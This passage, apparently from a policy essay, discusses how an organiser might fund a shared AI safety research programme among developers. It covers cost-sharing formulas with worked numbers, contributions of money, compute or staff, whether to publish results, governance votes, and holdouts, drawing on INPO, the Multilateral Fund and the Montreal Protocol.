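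Franklin's advice can fail when one payer is very large. If the large developer in the example starts by buying 6 units, the other two have no reason to add anything. The organiser should first ask the large developer for a conditional promise, such as $8.2 million if the others pay $1.8 million between them. The organiser can then show the others that developer's name, while the research still depends on their paying.

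The first participants also influence who joins later. An invitation listing five American companies may reassure a sixth but deter the Chinese government. If a programme needs both the United States and China, the organiser could approach one institution in each country privately before announcing anything. Private approaches take longer, and either side may leak the plan.

The careless developer needs an early invitation too, but perhaps not a bill. Its engineers can say which precautions they would actually use, which is worth knowing before anyone spends the money. (The White House Accord gives an organiser a place to start, because the six signatories agreed to meet regularly on safety standards, according to Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.)

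### The basis for shares

An organiser could divide the bill equally, by revenue or by computing power. In this invented case, three companies split a budget of $30 million:

| Company | AI revenue | Share of the three's training compute | Equal shares | By revenue | By compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 billion | 30% | $10 million | $20 million | $9 million |
| B | $8 billion | 50% | $10 million | $8 million | $15 million |
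| C | $2 billion | 20% | $10 million | $2 million | $6 million |

Company A prefers shares based on compute, and the other two prefer shares based on revenue. Equal shares are the easiest to explain and give every company the same claim to a vote, but they burden C the most.

Cost shares based on revenue reflect developers' ability to pay, and auditors already check revenue figures. But Google earns most of its money from advertising, and it could argue with an organiser for months over how much of that counts as AI revenue. A young company may also train a dangerous model before it has much revenue. Compute tracks the risk a developer creates more closely, since the most capable models usually need the most compute. But companies keep their compute figures secret, and a charge on all compute would also make safety experiments more expensive.

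Whichever basis it uses, a purely proportional formula may charge smaller members too much. Suppose the three developers in the running example have revenues of $6 billion, $3 billion and $1 billion, in proportion to their benefits. If they were charged proportional shares of $6 million, $3 million and $1 million, two of them would not take part. If the formula exempts each company's first $2.4 billion of revenue, the large developer pays $8.57 million, the middle one $1.43 million and the small one nothing. All three are better off than without an agreement, at r = 0 and at r = 0.5. A real organiser wouldn't know where to set the exemption, but could start high and lower it at a later renewal.

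### Money, computing power or staff

Unlike one company's credits, money can pay for staff and for tests of any company's models. But a developer may give computing power more readily, because spare capacity costs it less than the list price.

Lending staff is a third way to contribute. INPO has 300 employees and about 60 people on loan from the industry (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). A borrowed engineer knows how a plant really works, and the employer benefits privately from the new ideas the engineer takes home. An AI company would worry more about what its engineer might tell a competitor, or learn from one, so secondments suit work on shared testing methods better than inspections of unreleased models.

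If the organiser accepts all three, they have to state in the invitation what each is worth. They could count computing power at what it costs the donor and cap it as a share of the payment. Similarly, the Multilateral Fund lets a country provide up to a fifth of its contribution through its own projects with recipient countries.

### What to publish

Suppose each of five developers has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and a new method would halve that chance. The combined risk is nearly 10%. If the programme publishes the method and all five use it, the risk falls to about 5%. If the programme's three members keep it to themselves, the risk falls only to about 7%, and the members are still exposed to accidents at the other two developers.

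Sharing results only with members could still be the safer choice if it persuaded the other two to join, or if the research would otherwise have no funding. Exclusivity seems less likely to persuade the careless developer, which may not value the method enough to pay for it. Members who want a lead over their competitors have a reason to exaggerate how much exclusivity helps with fundraising.

An organiser can often avoid this choice by publishing the research and charging for services. For example, anyone could read how to test a model for deception, but only paying members would get help running the test, training for their staff and a confidential report on the results. Some findings shouldn't be published, such as a working method for bypassing a model's safeguards. The programme should send those privately to every developer that needs them, including ones that haven't paid.

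### Who governs

A developer that pays 82% of the cost, as the large one does in the example, will expect a say in how the programme spends the money. Votes in proportion to payment would give it complete control. It might choose research that suits its own models or delay an embarrassing result, and the other members would have less reason to stay. If each developer had one vote, the two smaller ones, which together contribute 18%, could spend the large developer's money as they liked.

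The Multilateral Fund's executive committee has seven members from countries that pay and seven from countries that can receive money. If they can't agree, a decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. An AI programme could require a majority of its funders and a majority of independent scientists for its decisions. This would protect both groups but slow decisions and cause some deadlocks.

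Funders have a legitimate interest in the budget and broad aims, but much less in individual grants or test results. The invitation can therefore let them vote on the budget and aims, and leave grants and test results to people whom no member employs. Fixing payments for several years would make this independence more credible, because a member couldn't withdraw its money after a bad result. But if Fearon is right about long agreements, such payments would also be harder to negotiate than annual ones.

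### If someone declines

The acceptable shares calculated earlier assume that a refusal would leave only the 6 units the large developer buys by itself, but that threat is not credible. If the small developer refuses, the other two still gain by funding 9 units together, and the small one gets those free. It values the tenth unit at about $105,000, so that is the most it will pay. If the middle developer refuses, the other two would do best with 7 units, so it will pay at most $1.07 million to raise the total from 7 to 10. The full programme is still possible, but the large developer must pay at least $8.82 million of the $10 million.

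The organiser could try to make the threat believable by having an outside trustee hold the money and return it unless all three sign. But the two willing developers could still sign a new agreement the next day, and the small one knows it. An all-or-nothing rule is more believable when the programme can't work without everyone, as with a promise not to release a dangerous kind of model.

For a research fund, it is usually better to state in advance what will happen at each level of support. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed at least eleven ratifications from parties that together used two thirds of the chemicals it controlled, so no single small country could block it. An invitation to pay could likewise state that the fund opens once companies with two thirds of the group's AI revenue have signed, and that it will pay for fewer projects if the rest stay out.

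The invitation should also say how a developer can join later. Charging latecomers for the years they missed removes a reason to wait, but it makes joining more expensive for a company that may already be reluctant. Waiving the charge makes sense for a developer whose accidents would hurt everyone else, even though members that paid from the start may resent it.
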